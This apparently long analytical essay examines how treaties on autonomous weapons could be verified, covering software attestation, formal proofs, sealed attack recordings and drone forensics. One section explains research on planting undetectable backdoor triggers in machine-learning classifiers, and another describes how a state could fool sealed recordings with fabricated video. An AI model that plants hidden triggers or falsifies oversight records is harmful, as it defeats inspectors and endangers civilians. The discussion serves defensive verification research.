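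Inspectors might have found evidence of the program. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that they thought made sense only for weapons, though their hosts denied it. But the experts were guided by the defector's information, so even this visit depended on a human source.

Members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a verification system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. These objections match the two problems Vaynman and Volpe expect in the dead zone, though they may also have been a pretext.

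The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members returned to the subject of verification, putting it on the agenda of a new working group on strengthening the convention. They asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would pioneer an AI system for verifying it, but he did not explain how the system would work.

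AI could plausibly help by searching scientific papers, equipment orders and satellite pictures for anything unusual. But a state hiding a programme would not publish papers that revealed it, and much of the equipment has innocent uses. With thousands of legitimate laboratories to watch, most alarms would probably be false, and the convention gives nobody the right to visit a laboratory to check.

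### Cyber weapons

No treaty limits cyber weapons, so there are no declarations or inspections to assess. The closest thing is a set of voluntary norms for states that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015, including one against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

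A ban on possessing cyber weapons would be very hard to check. A cyber weapon is often a program that uses an unknown flaw in somebody else's software. Security companies write similar programs to test their customers' defences, and a copy fits on a memory stick. Inspectors can count missiles without damaging them, but showing them a cyber weapon could make it useless, since anyone who learns about the flaw can repair it.

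Targeting software shares the first difficulties but only part of the last, since a drone would probably still work against many targets after an enemy had learned how it recognises them. States may also have avoided a cyber treaty for the simpler reason that they find cyber weapons useful for spying as well as sabotage. The lack of a treaty is consistent with the dead zone theory but doesn't show that verification was the main obstacle.

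Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, states should regulate behaviour rather than capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an attack. The Ukrainian blackout shows the appeal and the drawback of this approach, since investigators could study what had happened, but only after the power had failed.

### What preparation could change

Baker is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, partly because he considers an easier problem, which is how to verify rules on training large AI models with thousands of specialised chips. He concludes that two preparations would reduce the main foreseeable verification problems to a size that states have managed in nuclear arms control.

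One necessary preparation is for engineers to develop affordable ways for inspectors to check what chips had been doing without exposing the owner's data or giving saboteurs a new way in. A tamper-evident log on each chip might do this. Similarly, under the nuclear treaty New START, the host country placed a soft cover over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

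The other is institutional. States would set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend quickly if they became more worried. Nuclear verification grew this way. The IAEA began with research reactors, later covered all declared nuclear facilities, and received powers to look for secret ones only after Iraq's secret nuclear program came to light. The superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. But the early system left gaps for decades, and four countries built secret facilities in the meantime.

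Baker also estimates, very roughly, that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than states already accept paying for nuclear inspections. The IAEA's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million. His conclusion is conditional because the technical methods did not exist when he wrote, and governments cared much less about AI than about nuclear war. He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which such rules would affect.

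The argument applies to some weapons software. One of Baker's examples is a rule that large models used in autonomous weapons must undergo training that makes them harder to fool. If a weapon depends on a model that only a large data centre can produce, inspectors might be able to check how developers trained the model.

They would still not know whether a given drone was running that model, or whether it waited for an operator. Many drones also don't need such a large model. A program that recognises vehicles can be trained on far fewer chips than a leading language model, and the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike carried a small computer that anyone can buy. Baker says his conclusions depend on people not being able to use ordinary chips to get around the rules. People can do this with small targeting programs, so his optimism does not extend to most of the drones that worry the diplomats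 in Geneva.

### Conditions other than verification

Verification was only one of the factors that decided whether past treaties succeeded. Lamberth and Scharre group the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. A treaty is desirable if states think a weapon's horror or destabilising effects outweigh its military value. It is feasible if the rule is clear, states can obey it and check on one another, and only a few of them need to agree.

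Military value seems to matter most in whether states give up a weapon. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have largely given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept theirs, because nothing else does what a nuclear weapon does. CNAS reports that two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, studied the history separately and also found that effectiveness was arguably the most important factor. This makes a ban on autonomous drones harder to achieve, because an army whose radio links are jammed has an obvious use for a drone that can finish its mission alone.

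Treaties need clear wording because armies exploit gaps. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. Armies would look for similar ways around a treaty that forbade drones from "selecting" targets, for example by having an operator approve a hundred targets with one click.

A state's ability to obey a rule is easier to overlook. Germany and Britain both held back from bombing cities at the start of the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. An autonomous weapon could also break a rule by accident if its software mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle, and the victims would have no reason to believe it was unintended.

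The number of states involved also makes agreement harder. Two superpowers could settle most questions about long-range missiles between themselves, but dozens of countries can build or buy armed drones. States have sometimes found it easier to ban a weapon before their armies depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers. That opportunity is shrinking for drones that choose their own targets, as armies put more autonomy into the weapons they already use.

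Several missile treaties limited whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because outsiders could see a missile more easily than what was inside it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest making limits on AI weapons easier to check in the same way. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software, so that finding even one in a depot would prove a violation.

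Inspectors would still have to worry about hobby drones that soldiers could arm in an afternoon, but they would no longer need to read any code. However, armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, which are among the most heavily used weapons in Ukraine. Few governments that have watched that war are likely to agree.

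## Why software is hard to inspect

A treaty that lets armies keep remotely piloted drones has to distinguish them from drones that choose their own targets, and the two may differ only in their software. For example, one of the hypothetical government's 400 drones, armed with a small missile, fires only on an operator's command when it runs its ordinary control program. With a different program, the same aircraft finds and attacks a target without an operator's command.

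Inspectors would have to show that the drone lacks this second option. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called this "virtually impossible" and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want a ban, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty. They argued that if a drone can already find and track targets and waits only for a "go" signal, making it autonomous could be as simple as changing a setting. Otherwise, something new might have to be installed.

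Altmann still held this view eleven years later. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), he proposes checking records of individual attacks afterwards because he thinks inspecting the software beforehand would not work. He also quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" but wanted research into ways of verifying it.

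Imagining a host government that cooperates fully helps show how far the technical claim ("virtually impossible") and the political claim ("too intrusive") are each true.

### An inspection with full cooperation

The host begins by handing over the source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The inspectors can then study what the program would do if a drone ran it, but the code doesn't show them what any actual drone runs. They also have to trust that the code is complete, including the parts that outside suppliers wrote. This step exposes the most secrets, such as how the drone recognises a tank and how it finds its way when an enemy jams its navigation.

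Britain has tried something similar with telecommunications equipment. In 2010 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire, where specialists examined products the company sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the British government vetted the staff to the same level as its own intelligence officers. An oversight board of British officials, telecoms companies and Huawei executives supervised the work. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), Huawei's headquarters approved the centre's new building to hold all of the company's source code.

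A secretive owner may let outsiders read its code, as Huawei did in Britain, if both sides trust the readers and the building where they work. But Huawei risked losing customers there if it refused, whereas an army would be showing its code to people it might have to fight.

Next, the inspectors run the source code through a compiler, which translates it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a processor can execute. If their binary is identical to the host's, they know the host's program came from that source code. They have to trust the compiler, since a rigged one could add instructions that aren't in the source code. The host also has to reveal its build tools, but these are much less sensitive than the source code.

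Getting an identical binary is hard because build tools often insert details such as the date, so two builds can differ even when nobody has tampered with the code. Huawei struggled with this for years. Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quotes the board's complaint that the company could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary". British officials wanted the centre to show routinely that the programs installed in networks matched those it could build from the source code it held, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. Without such a match, Huawei could in theory have shown the inspectors a clean version and installed another, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* pointed out.

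The HCSEC Oversight Board attributed its concerns to defects in Huawei's software engineering and did not claim to have caught the company cheating. It saw no material progress on those defects in 2018. Its *Annual Report 2021* recorded progress on matching binaries, ten years after the centre opened. Weapons inspectors could expect at least as much trouble from a host that was merely disorganised, and they would find it hard to tell whether the host was deceiving them.

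Once the inspectors have a trusted binary, they compute its hash. A common type of hash is 256 bits long, however large the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, so files with matching hashes are the same, as long as the mathematics behind the hash is sound. The hash reveals almost nothing about the program, because nobody can reconstruct the program from it.

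However, a hash covers only the files that went into it. The drone also reads maps, radio settings and perhaps a library of target images, which its crew may change before each flight. Including these files will make the hash change constantly for innocent reasons, but if they are left out, inspectors will miss some of what governs the drone's behaviour.

Finally, the inspectors have to confirm that each drone is running the approved program. This requires attestation, which some researchers also want to use on AI chips in data centres. A security chip in the drone computes the program's hash as the main processor starts up, then signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The inspectors can't rely on a hash reported by the program itself, because a forbidden program could report the approved hash. They also send a new random number each time, which the chip includes in the signed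 statement so that nobody can reuse an old statement.

A valid statement proves that a chip holding that key measured the approved program. The inspectors have to trust that nobody else has the key, that the chip is really in the drone in front of them, and that the drone has no processor that the chip does not measure. If the host's own industry made the chip, the inspectors have reason to doubt it. If a foreign company made it, the host may fear that it contains a backdoor into its aircraft. The statement reveals little about the software, but it does show the inspectors that a particular drone exists and works.

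If all this succeeds, the inspectors know that on the day of their visit the 400 drones were running a program whose source code they have read. They may not understand everything the program can do, and they don't know what the drones will run the next day.

### After the next update

Suppose an engineer installs a new version of the program the day after an inspection because an enemy has found a better way to jam the radio. The hash no longer matches, which shows that the program has changed but not how, because correcting one line alters the hash as thoroughly as adding the ability to choose targets does. The ease of such updates is one of Altmann's reasons for giving up on advance inspection.

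Frequent attestation would reveal the change sooner, but that helps only if breakout takes longer than the other side needs to respond. Inspectors would still have to read the new version.

A treaty could require the host to submit every update for approval before installing it. The British centre gives a rough idea of the work involved. In 2018 its 38 staff completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger systems, or about 1.1 evaluations per person. If a treaty covered 50 types of drone and each was updated monthly, the inspectorate would have to evaluate 600 versions a year and, at the British rate, would need about 540 staff. This estimate is probably too high, because inspectors could concentrate on what had changed, and the British centre also had to look for careless mistakes that would not matter to a weapons treaty. But the centre aimed to evaluate each relevant product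 at least once every two years, and a drone updated monthly would go through 24 versions in that time.

Delay would be a bigger obstacle than cost. An army that is losing drones to a new jammer will not wait for foreign inspectors to approve a fix, and it will be even less willing to show them how the fix works.

Governments have trouble deciding which software updates matter, even for their own weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a review after model updates. The directive doesn't define which updates are substantial enough to need new testing, or say how often to re-examine a model that keeps learning. If the Pentagon hasn't settled this for its own weapons, two rival governments will find it hard to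 write a rule for a treaty.

Some weapons could switch to AI control without a software update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed attacks depending on the mission. Inspectors could read its software, confirm that every aircraft runs it, and still not know which mode the crew will choose.

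### What no general procedure can decide

The inspectors may also misunderstand the code they read, and a theorem seems to make this unavoidable. The theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written, such as "never fires without an operator's approval." If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

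If a perfect checker existed, it could tell whether any given drone program would ever fire without approval. An inspector could then take any program *P*, such as one that searches for a certain kind of number, and write a drone program that first runs *P*, with no access to the missile, and fires without approval as soon as *P* finishes. This drone program breaks the rule only if *P* finishes, so the checker could tell her whether any *P* finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

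The theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory, and a drone's memory is finite. But even one kilobyte can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different patterns (a number with more than 2,400 digits), far too many for anyone to check one by one.

But the inspectors only have to judge one particular program, not every possible program, and some programs are easy to judge. For example, a program that has no means of sending a command to the missile cannot fire it without approval. The inspectors can also refuse to approve any program they cannot prove compliant. Rice's theorem implies that they will then reject some harmless programs, but a cooperative host can rewrite those more simply.

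The treaty could require every command to fire to pass through a gate, a small separate program that is easy to check. The gate would release the missile only after receiving a message that names the target and carries a signature from the operator's console. The rest of the software could be as complicated as the host likes, because it could not fire the missile by itself. Inspectors would then have to analyse only the gate, perhaps a few hundred lines of code. In 2009 Australian researchers completed a computer-checked proof that a larger program does what its specification requires. That program was seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof assumes that the hardware works properly, as a proof about the gate would too.

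A gate would also let the host change its navigation and tracking software every week without showing it to anyone, as long as the gate's own hash stayed the same.

The design has several weaknesses, though. The inspectors would have to examine the wiring to make sure nothing else could trigger the missile. A signature shows that a message came from the right console, but not that a person considered the target or was even in the room. Some drones have no missile to hold back because they attack by crashing into their targets. On these, the gate would have to control the steering, so it would no longer be small or simple. The host also keeps the aircraft, so its mechanics could remove the gates in a crisis. Removing them would be slower than uploading a program, but no proof about the code could prevent it.

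Gubrud and Altmann's judgement therefore holds for drones that were not designed to be inspected, which probably includes almost every drone in service. It is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle, since engineers could build a drone with software that inspectors could check. Armies would have to want such a drone even though it could not attack while an enemy was jamming its radio.

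### Networks that nobody can read

Source code contains instructions that somebody wrote, such as one to hold fire if no command has arrived. But modern software for recognising vehicles usually relies on a neural network. The network consists of millions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the network gives mostly correct answers. An inspector who reads the weights will not find a line that shows how the network responds to an image of a bus.

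Researchers are developing methods to work out what the parts of a network do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that these methods cannot yet give conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They contrast this with nuclear arms control, where inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently.

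Inspectors could instead test the network on many pictures. This would show how it usually behaves, but they could easily miss a rare input that somebody had prepared in advance. Suppose the network behaves differently only when 64 particular bits of the input have particular values. At a million random tests a second, the inspectors would need nearly 600,000 years on average to find such an input.

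Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, even a cleverer method would not let inspectors find the hidden behaviour. Their proof concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in which a dishonest trainer has planted a hidden trigger. Anyone who knows the secret can change the classifier's answer by slightly altering an input. To everyone else, the classifier appears to work normally.

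One of the paper's proofs applies to any classifier but assumes that the inspectors can only supply inputs and look at the outputs. The trigger is based on a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. The only cryptographic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but impractical to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on it too. However, inspectors who can read the whole program might find the trigger, because the construction does not hide the part that checks signatures.

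Another proof assumes that inspectors have the network's design, all its weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it needs. No efficient test can tell the altered network from one trained honestly unless the test can also solve certain mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The result holds only for particular training methods and for networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than those that recognise vehicles today. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended this kind of result to some deeper networks, with restrictions on their structure.

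Some hidden triggers can still be detected. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that enter a network only through the labels on its training examples. A defender who can see the whole network, and who has as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule behind it. Kaneko argues that training a network to obey a rule is a way of learning the rule, so the defender can repeat what the attacker did. This would be of limited use to arms inspectors, who might never obtain such examples. Kaneko's result also does not cover an attacker who controls the weights and the random numbers as well as the labels, as a government that trains its own networks does.

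Inspectors might do better to neutralise a trigger without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is possible for some of the tasks a network might perform. Training the network a little more does not reliably remove the trigger, because the 2022 paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network so that the standard training method no longer changes it. The same paper suggests that a verifier could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training. For a weapon, this arrangement would also mean letting a rival take part in development.

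Hidden triggers are probably not the main worry with the 400 drones, because a government that can install a new program overnight has little reason to hide anything in the old one. Triggers would matter more if a treaty froze the software and relied on an approved version for years. A gate would still prevent a tampered network from firing by itself, but the network's output could mislead the operator who approves the strike.

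### Four properties of software

Fujimoto and Benz list the intangible nature of software as an obstacle to verification, along with rapid development and the difficulty of telling civilian uses from military ones. It is useful to separate four properties of software, because better tools would help with some much more than with others.

Destroying a missile leaves a government with one fewer, but software is easy to copy. A government that deletes its autonomous control program in front of inspectors may have another copy on a disk somewhere, and no tool can prove that it doesn't. Engineers could build drones that run only approved programs, which would make a spare copy useless until somebody replaced the hardware.

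Software also leaves little physical trace. According to Fujimoto and Benz, inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Two control programs on the same type of drone give off no comparable signal. Better tools could help most here, because attestation gives inspectors something to measure. Field trials do leave traces, and Gubrud and Altmann thought large ones would be hard to conceal.

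Software can change within hours. Automated proofs could speed up the review of each update, and frequent attestation could expose an unapproved update the day a crew installs it. Neither would give the other side more time to prepare its defences, and the host could stop the drones from reporting just before it attacked.

Finally, forbidden software runs on the same hardware as permitted software. A drone's processor may run software that recognises tanks on one flight and power lines on the next, and the processor itself is legal in both cases. No inspection tool can ease this problem, so negotiators would have to change what the treaty allows armies to build. They could require gates or forbid armed drones to carry powerful processors. Altmann thinks a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be best for verification, but he does not expect the roughly 40 countries with armed drones to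 give them up any time soon.

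## Checking after an attack whether a human was in control

Because armies will keep their armed drones, Altmann would check the attacks rather than the software. He and Mark Gubrud worked out the idea in 2013. Their treaty would require an identifiable person to choose the target and order the attack whenever an uncrewed weapon used force, and the state would have to keep evidence of this. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a drone had attacked on its own, rather than prove that it was incapable of doing so.

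In their post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann (2014) conceded that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but they thought a requirement for human control of each attack might well be verifiable. A state can produce evidence that somebody gave an order, but not that a capability doesn't exist.

### Sealing the record of an attack

Under Altmann's proposal, the armed forces would record each attack themselves and keep the recording. Watching attacks as they happen would be the most direct check, but he rules it out because it could interfere with military operations and give an enemy useful intelligence.

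The control station would record what the operator saw on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. In Altmann's 2024 version, the recording starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the order to attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggested storing the two identities on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work. The drone would separately record when it fired.

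Next, a "glass box" at the control station seals the recording by computing a hash of it and storing the hash with the time of the order. The name is a play on "black box", since everyone would know how the box's hardware and software work. A similar box on the drone detects the firing, records the time and seals the drone's data. Immediately after the attack, the control station sends its hash to the drone's box as evidence that the two were in contact.

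An international treaty organisation would collect the codes during regular inspections, when its staff would also check that the boxes worked. Altmann adds that it could instead download the codes from a national server over a secure channel. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the whole database would learn nothing useful. This is slightly too optimistic, since the time stamps would show how many attacks a country had made and when.

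Only the treaty organisation could demand a recording. In the 2013 scheme it needed enough evidence to support a suspicion, and the 2014 post added that it might also have a quota of random checks. Altmann's later version allows both. The organisation would wait until the recording no longer mattered to the fighting, which he thinks could take months but probably not much more than a year. The state would then hand over the file, and the organisation would compute the file's hash and compare it with the one it already held.

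### One disputed strike

Suppose one of the hypothetical government's 400 drones destroys a lorry at a river crossing and kills six farm workers. The neighbouring country says its jammers had cut the drone's radio link, so software must have chosen the target. The government says an operator chose it.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Operator marks the lorry | Control station's recording |
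| 14:02:19 | Operator orders the attack | Control station's recording and time stamp |
| 14:02:20 | Drone fires | Drone's data and time stamp |
| 14:02:24 | Control station's code reaches the drone | Drone's glass box |

Three weeks later, inspectors on a routine visit download the codes. The neighbour complains, and after eight months the treaty organisation asks for the recording.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the box sealed it, seconds after the strike. The inspectors can watch the operator find the lorry, mark it and order the attack, and check that the order came before the missile left. The radio link was working four seconds later, which counts against the neighbour's account. The inspectors also see what the operator saw, and they may conclude that anyone should have recognised the people in the lorry as farm workers. In that case a human was in control,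 but the attack may still have been a war crime.

If the hashes differ, the state may have edited the recording or sent the wrong file. A disk fault that altered a single bit would also change the hash, so an honest state would need to keep several copies.

The inspectors might instead find that the drone fired but never received a code from the control station. That would suggest that no operator ordered the attack, but jamming could have broken the link just after a genuine order. A sealed recording at the control station, stamped 14:02:19, would support the owner's account, though with less certainty than before. If no registered drone fired at 14:02, the codes cannot show whether the owner used an unregistered drone or somebody else attacked the lorry.

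A matching hash shows that the recording has not changed since the glass box sealed it, but not that the recording was genuine. The cameras belong to the state, which could let the drone choose the target, have a program at the control station issue the order, and feed the box fabricated video of an operator's hands. It would have to do this within seconds for every autonomous attack, because it could not know which ones the inspectors would ask about. This would be hard, but artificial video has become much easier to make since 2013. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

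### Evidence the attacker does not control

In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025), Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, looked for evidence that does not depend on the attacker's cooperation. He drew on *Sherlock Drone*, an article about drone forensics he wrote with Marcel Plichta. Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million drones because they lose so many, and investigators can examine the ones that come down.

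A recovered drone may contain flight logs, pictures and video, and its parts may also provide evidence. Kallenborn would treat signs that a drone could not receive commands as strong evidence that it operated autonomously, and the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that it could not. He considers the presence of such a chip inconclusive, because it might only help the drone reach a target that a person chose. The small Nvidia computer in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia therefore does not establish whether a person chose the target.

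Both of his stronger inferences have exceptions. A drone without a receiver may have been flying to coordinates that somebody entered before launch, so its wreckage shows that nobody could intervene but not that software chose the target. A weapon without an AI chip may also have chosen its own target. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, called the Israeli Harpy probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon. The Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar and then attacks it, and it doesn't need an AI chip to recognise the radar signal.

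Kallenborn would also look at how drones behave. A drone that reacts faster than any operator could is probably acting on its own, although an observer would need good sensors to measure this and might not know how long an operator had been waiting for the target to appear. Large numbers are another clue, especially if the drones adapt to events instead of following preset routes. Suppose 300 drones each attack a different target within one minute, and a person needs 15 seconds to judge a target. The attack would need 75 operators working without a pause. Altmann also lists speed and numbers as grounds for demanding recordings, so a state that claimed to have had 75 operators would have to produce recordings of them.

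Intercepted orders and a country's military doctrine and training could also help show whether a human was in control. But doctrine only makes an accusation more or less plausible, and governments that intercept orders often prefer to keep their sources secret.

Kallenborn does not estimate how often investigators would get usable evidence from a drone. Military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data, and investigators have fewer reference copies of their software than of commercial drones' software. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (2023) describes drone forensics as still relatively unexplored. As an invented example, if investigators reached half of the wrecks and could read the memory of one in five of those, they would have data on 10 per cent of attacks. They would probably lack the data to settle a particular dispute, but over a campaign of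 200 autonomous attacks they would have about 20 chances to detect that no human was in control.

The best-preserved drones will often be those that crashed or were shot down before attacking anything. Examining them can reveal what that type of drone can do, but not how one behaved in an attack. The wreckage also tends to end up with the country making the accusation, which could tamper with it by removing a receiver or adding a chip. Independent investigators would therefore have to reach the wreckage early or be able to show who had handled it.

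A dispute over Libya shows how an allegation can go further than the evidence supports. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn reports that the head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied this but acknowledged that Turkish drones could operate that way. The capability was hardly in dispute, and a sealed recording might have shown whether anyone had used it.

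### When the human only clicks

An operator who approves every suggestion within seconds satisfies a rule that a person must approve each attack, but may not be deciding anything. *Liable, but Not in Control?* calls this "quasi-automation", where people rubber-stamp an otherwise automatic decision. It discusses civilian examples, including social media moderation and border searches based on passenger records.

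Wreckage cannot reveal quasi-automation, because the drone receives the same command from a careful operator as from a careless one. Sealed recordings are much better evidence because they show how long each suggestion was on the screen, what information came with it and whether the operator ever refused one. Random checks of the recordings could reveal a habit of nominal approval. If one attack in a hundred had only nominal approval, a random sample of 300 recordings would include at least one of these about 95 per cent of the time.

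Inspectors would still have to recognise whether a human was in control. Two seconds may be enough to approve a strike if the operator has already watched the tank for ten minutes. A ten-second minimum would be easy to check, but an operator could meet it by waiting ten seconds and then clicking "approve". If an operator approves all 500 of the software's suggestions, the operator may be negligent or the software may be very accurate.

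The Pentagon's rules require an operator to "select" targets for semi-autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether the operator must point at a target or can simply say "Go" when there is only one candidate. Their own standard is much stricter and requires the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. If several targets are possible, the operator may have to make an unmistakable choice among them and then take another deliberate action to attack.

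Inspectors could fairly easily check a recording against that standard. But the standard would rule out much of what armies want from targeting software, which is useful because people rely on its assessments. A weaker standard would attract more states but leave inspectors arguing about what an operator was thinking.

A single order covering many targets raises a different difficulty. Suppose a commander tells a group of drones to attack any tank in a certain valley during the next two hours, and they destroy forty. Inspectors could see from the recordings that one human order led to forty attacks, but the treaty would have to specify whether this was allowed. Gubrud and Altmann would forbid it, because they want a human decision for each use of force. *Meaningful human command* (2023) instead explores directives that people settle before deploying an autonomous system, to keep people responsible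 for what it does. If a state sealed such a directive along with its other records, the inspectors would know who was responsible for the forty attacks, even though nobody had picked the individual tanks.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that states still disagree about how much human involvement the laws of war require. They thought digital logs might help investigators trace an attack to particular people. But they warned that many people may share in the decisions and that little is known about how autonomous weapons would affect such investigations.

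The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), a group of experts that the German foreign ministry funded to advise the UN talks, has done more work on a rule requiring human control than on how to check compliance with it. Its *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), is a four-page overview of challenges and possible solutions, and expressly does not offer a verification regime. iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) recommends putting the human element at the core of any regulation. Sauer, a member of the panel, likewise favours requiring human control rather than defining and counting forbidden weapons.

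In a 2019 statement, iPRAW also said that national reviews of new weapons would not be enough alone. iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021) compared the rules of five states and found that German and American reviews consider only a weapon's usual and intended uses. A review of a drone that officially waits for an operator might therefore ignore a mode in which it doesn't wait. The panel also found few national rules that directly address how armed forces may deploy autonomous weapons, so inspectors have few existing standards to apply to a recording.

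### When the evidence is missing

A drone that crashes into its target usually destroys its stored data. Altmann would have such a drone send its data just before the attack to the control station, where a glass box would seal it. He says the rules for these weapons still need work. The main problem is that the drone needs a radio link at the end of its flight, when an enemy may be jamming it. If an operator marks a lorry and the signal then disappears, the recording ends the same way whether the drone hits that lorry or chooses another. If there is also no wreckage, inspectors would have to compare the lorry in the recording with whatever the drone hit.

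A state at war may also refuse to open its records. Altmann's delay of up to about a year is meant to make releasing them harmless, but wars can last much longer. Even an old recording may reveal how well a sensor works or how operators search for targets. Gubrud and Altmann would let a state disclose only selected details, but *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of mobile AI devices will face severe political challenges in sensitive areas such as weapons.

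The seal is still useful if the state refuses, because the treaty organisation already has the hash. The state therefore cannot claim that it never made a recording, or later substitute an altered one. A treaty could also count refusal as a breach, but refusal would not prove that an attack was autonomous, any more than Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors proved that he had weapons to hide.

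An armed group outside the treaty would have no glass boxes, and nobody would be entitled to ask for its records, but Kallenborn's methods would still apply. They may even work better if the group flies commercial drones, because investigators already know the parts and software. Home-made drones are harder to investigate. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, notes that ISIS used PixHawk flight controllers in drones it built itself, and warns that 3D printing and easily available parts will produce more one-off designs. If investigators could trace the parts to a government that had joined the treaty, they could question that government.

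### Whether exposure would deter

Gubrud and Altmann argue that a credible risk of exposure would be enough to deter states from using autonomous weapons, though they do not claim that their scheme would catch everything. Routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test and keep remotely operated weapons would add to the risk of exposure. They expect national intelligence to reveal any forbidden activity large enough to be a strategic threat. They wrote in 2014 that, with all this in place, no party would risk a violation for the sake of "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits".

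Those benefits are less hypothetical now that jamming defeats so many remotely controlled drones. A government that believed autonomy would win a battle might accept an embarrassing report a year later. This delay is a serious weakness if the treaty is meant to prevent a surprise attack. It matters less if the treaty is meant to protect civilians, since many commanders and operators would have to worry about being investigated long after the war. Kallenborn argues that checking after the fact would not stop all use of autonomous weapons but could strengthen norms and deter particularly egregious cases.

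Random checks are also better at finding carelessness than deliberate evasion. A state that planned an autonomous attack could use drones without glass boxes. The attack would then not be in the records that inspectors sample, and they would learn of it only from victims, wreckage or intelligence. Sealed records and forensics therefore work best together, because outside evidence can show that an attack took place and the state's own records can show who ordered it.

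Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would ban states from developing, testing or stockpiling autonomous weapons, as well as from using them. Sealed records and wreckage do little to verify the bans on development, testing and stockpiling, because both come from weapons that have already flown. The government with 400 drones could produce a perfect recording of every attack for ten years while keeping a tested autonomous program on a server. These methods can support a rule that a person must control each attack, but they cannot verify that a state has given up developing the weapons, the promise McGinnis thought nobody could check.

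## Monitoring chips and data centres

Inspectors need evidence other than recordings and wreckage to check whether a state is still developing AI. Most proposals rely on monitoring the chips used to train AI models. If an important model takes thousands of specialised chips to train, inspectors can try to count the chips and find out how their owners are using them.

McGinnis's premise that people can do AI research in a garage, or on a college's budget, implies that there would be nothing to count.

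### How much computing a large model takes

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training runs of that year's most powerful models at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

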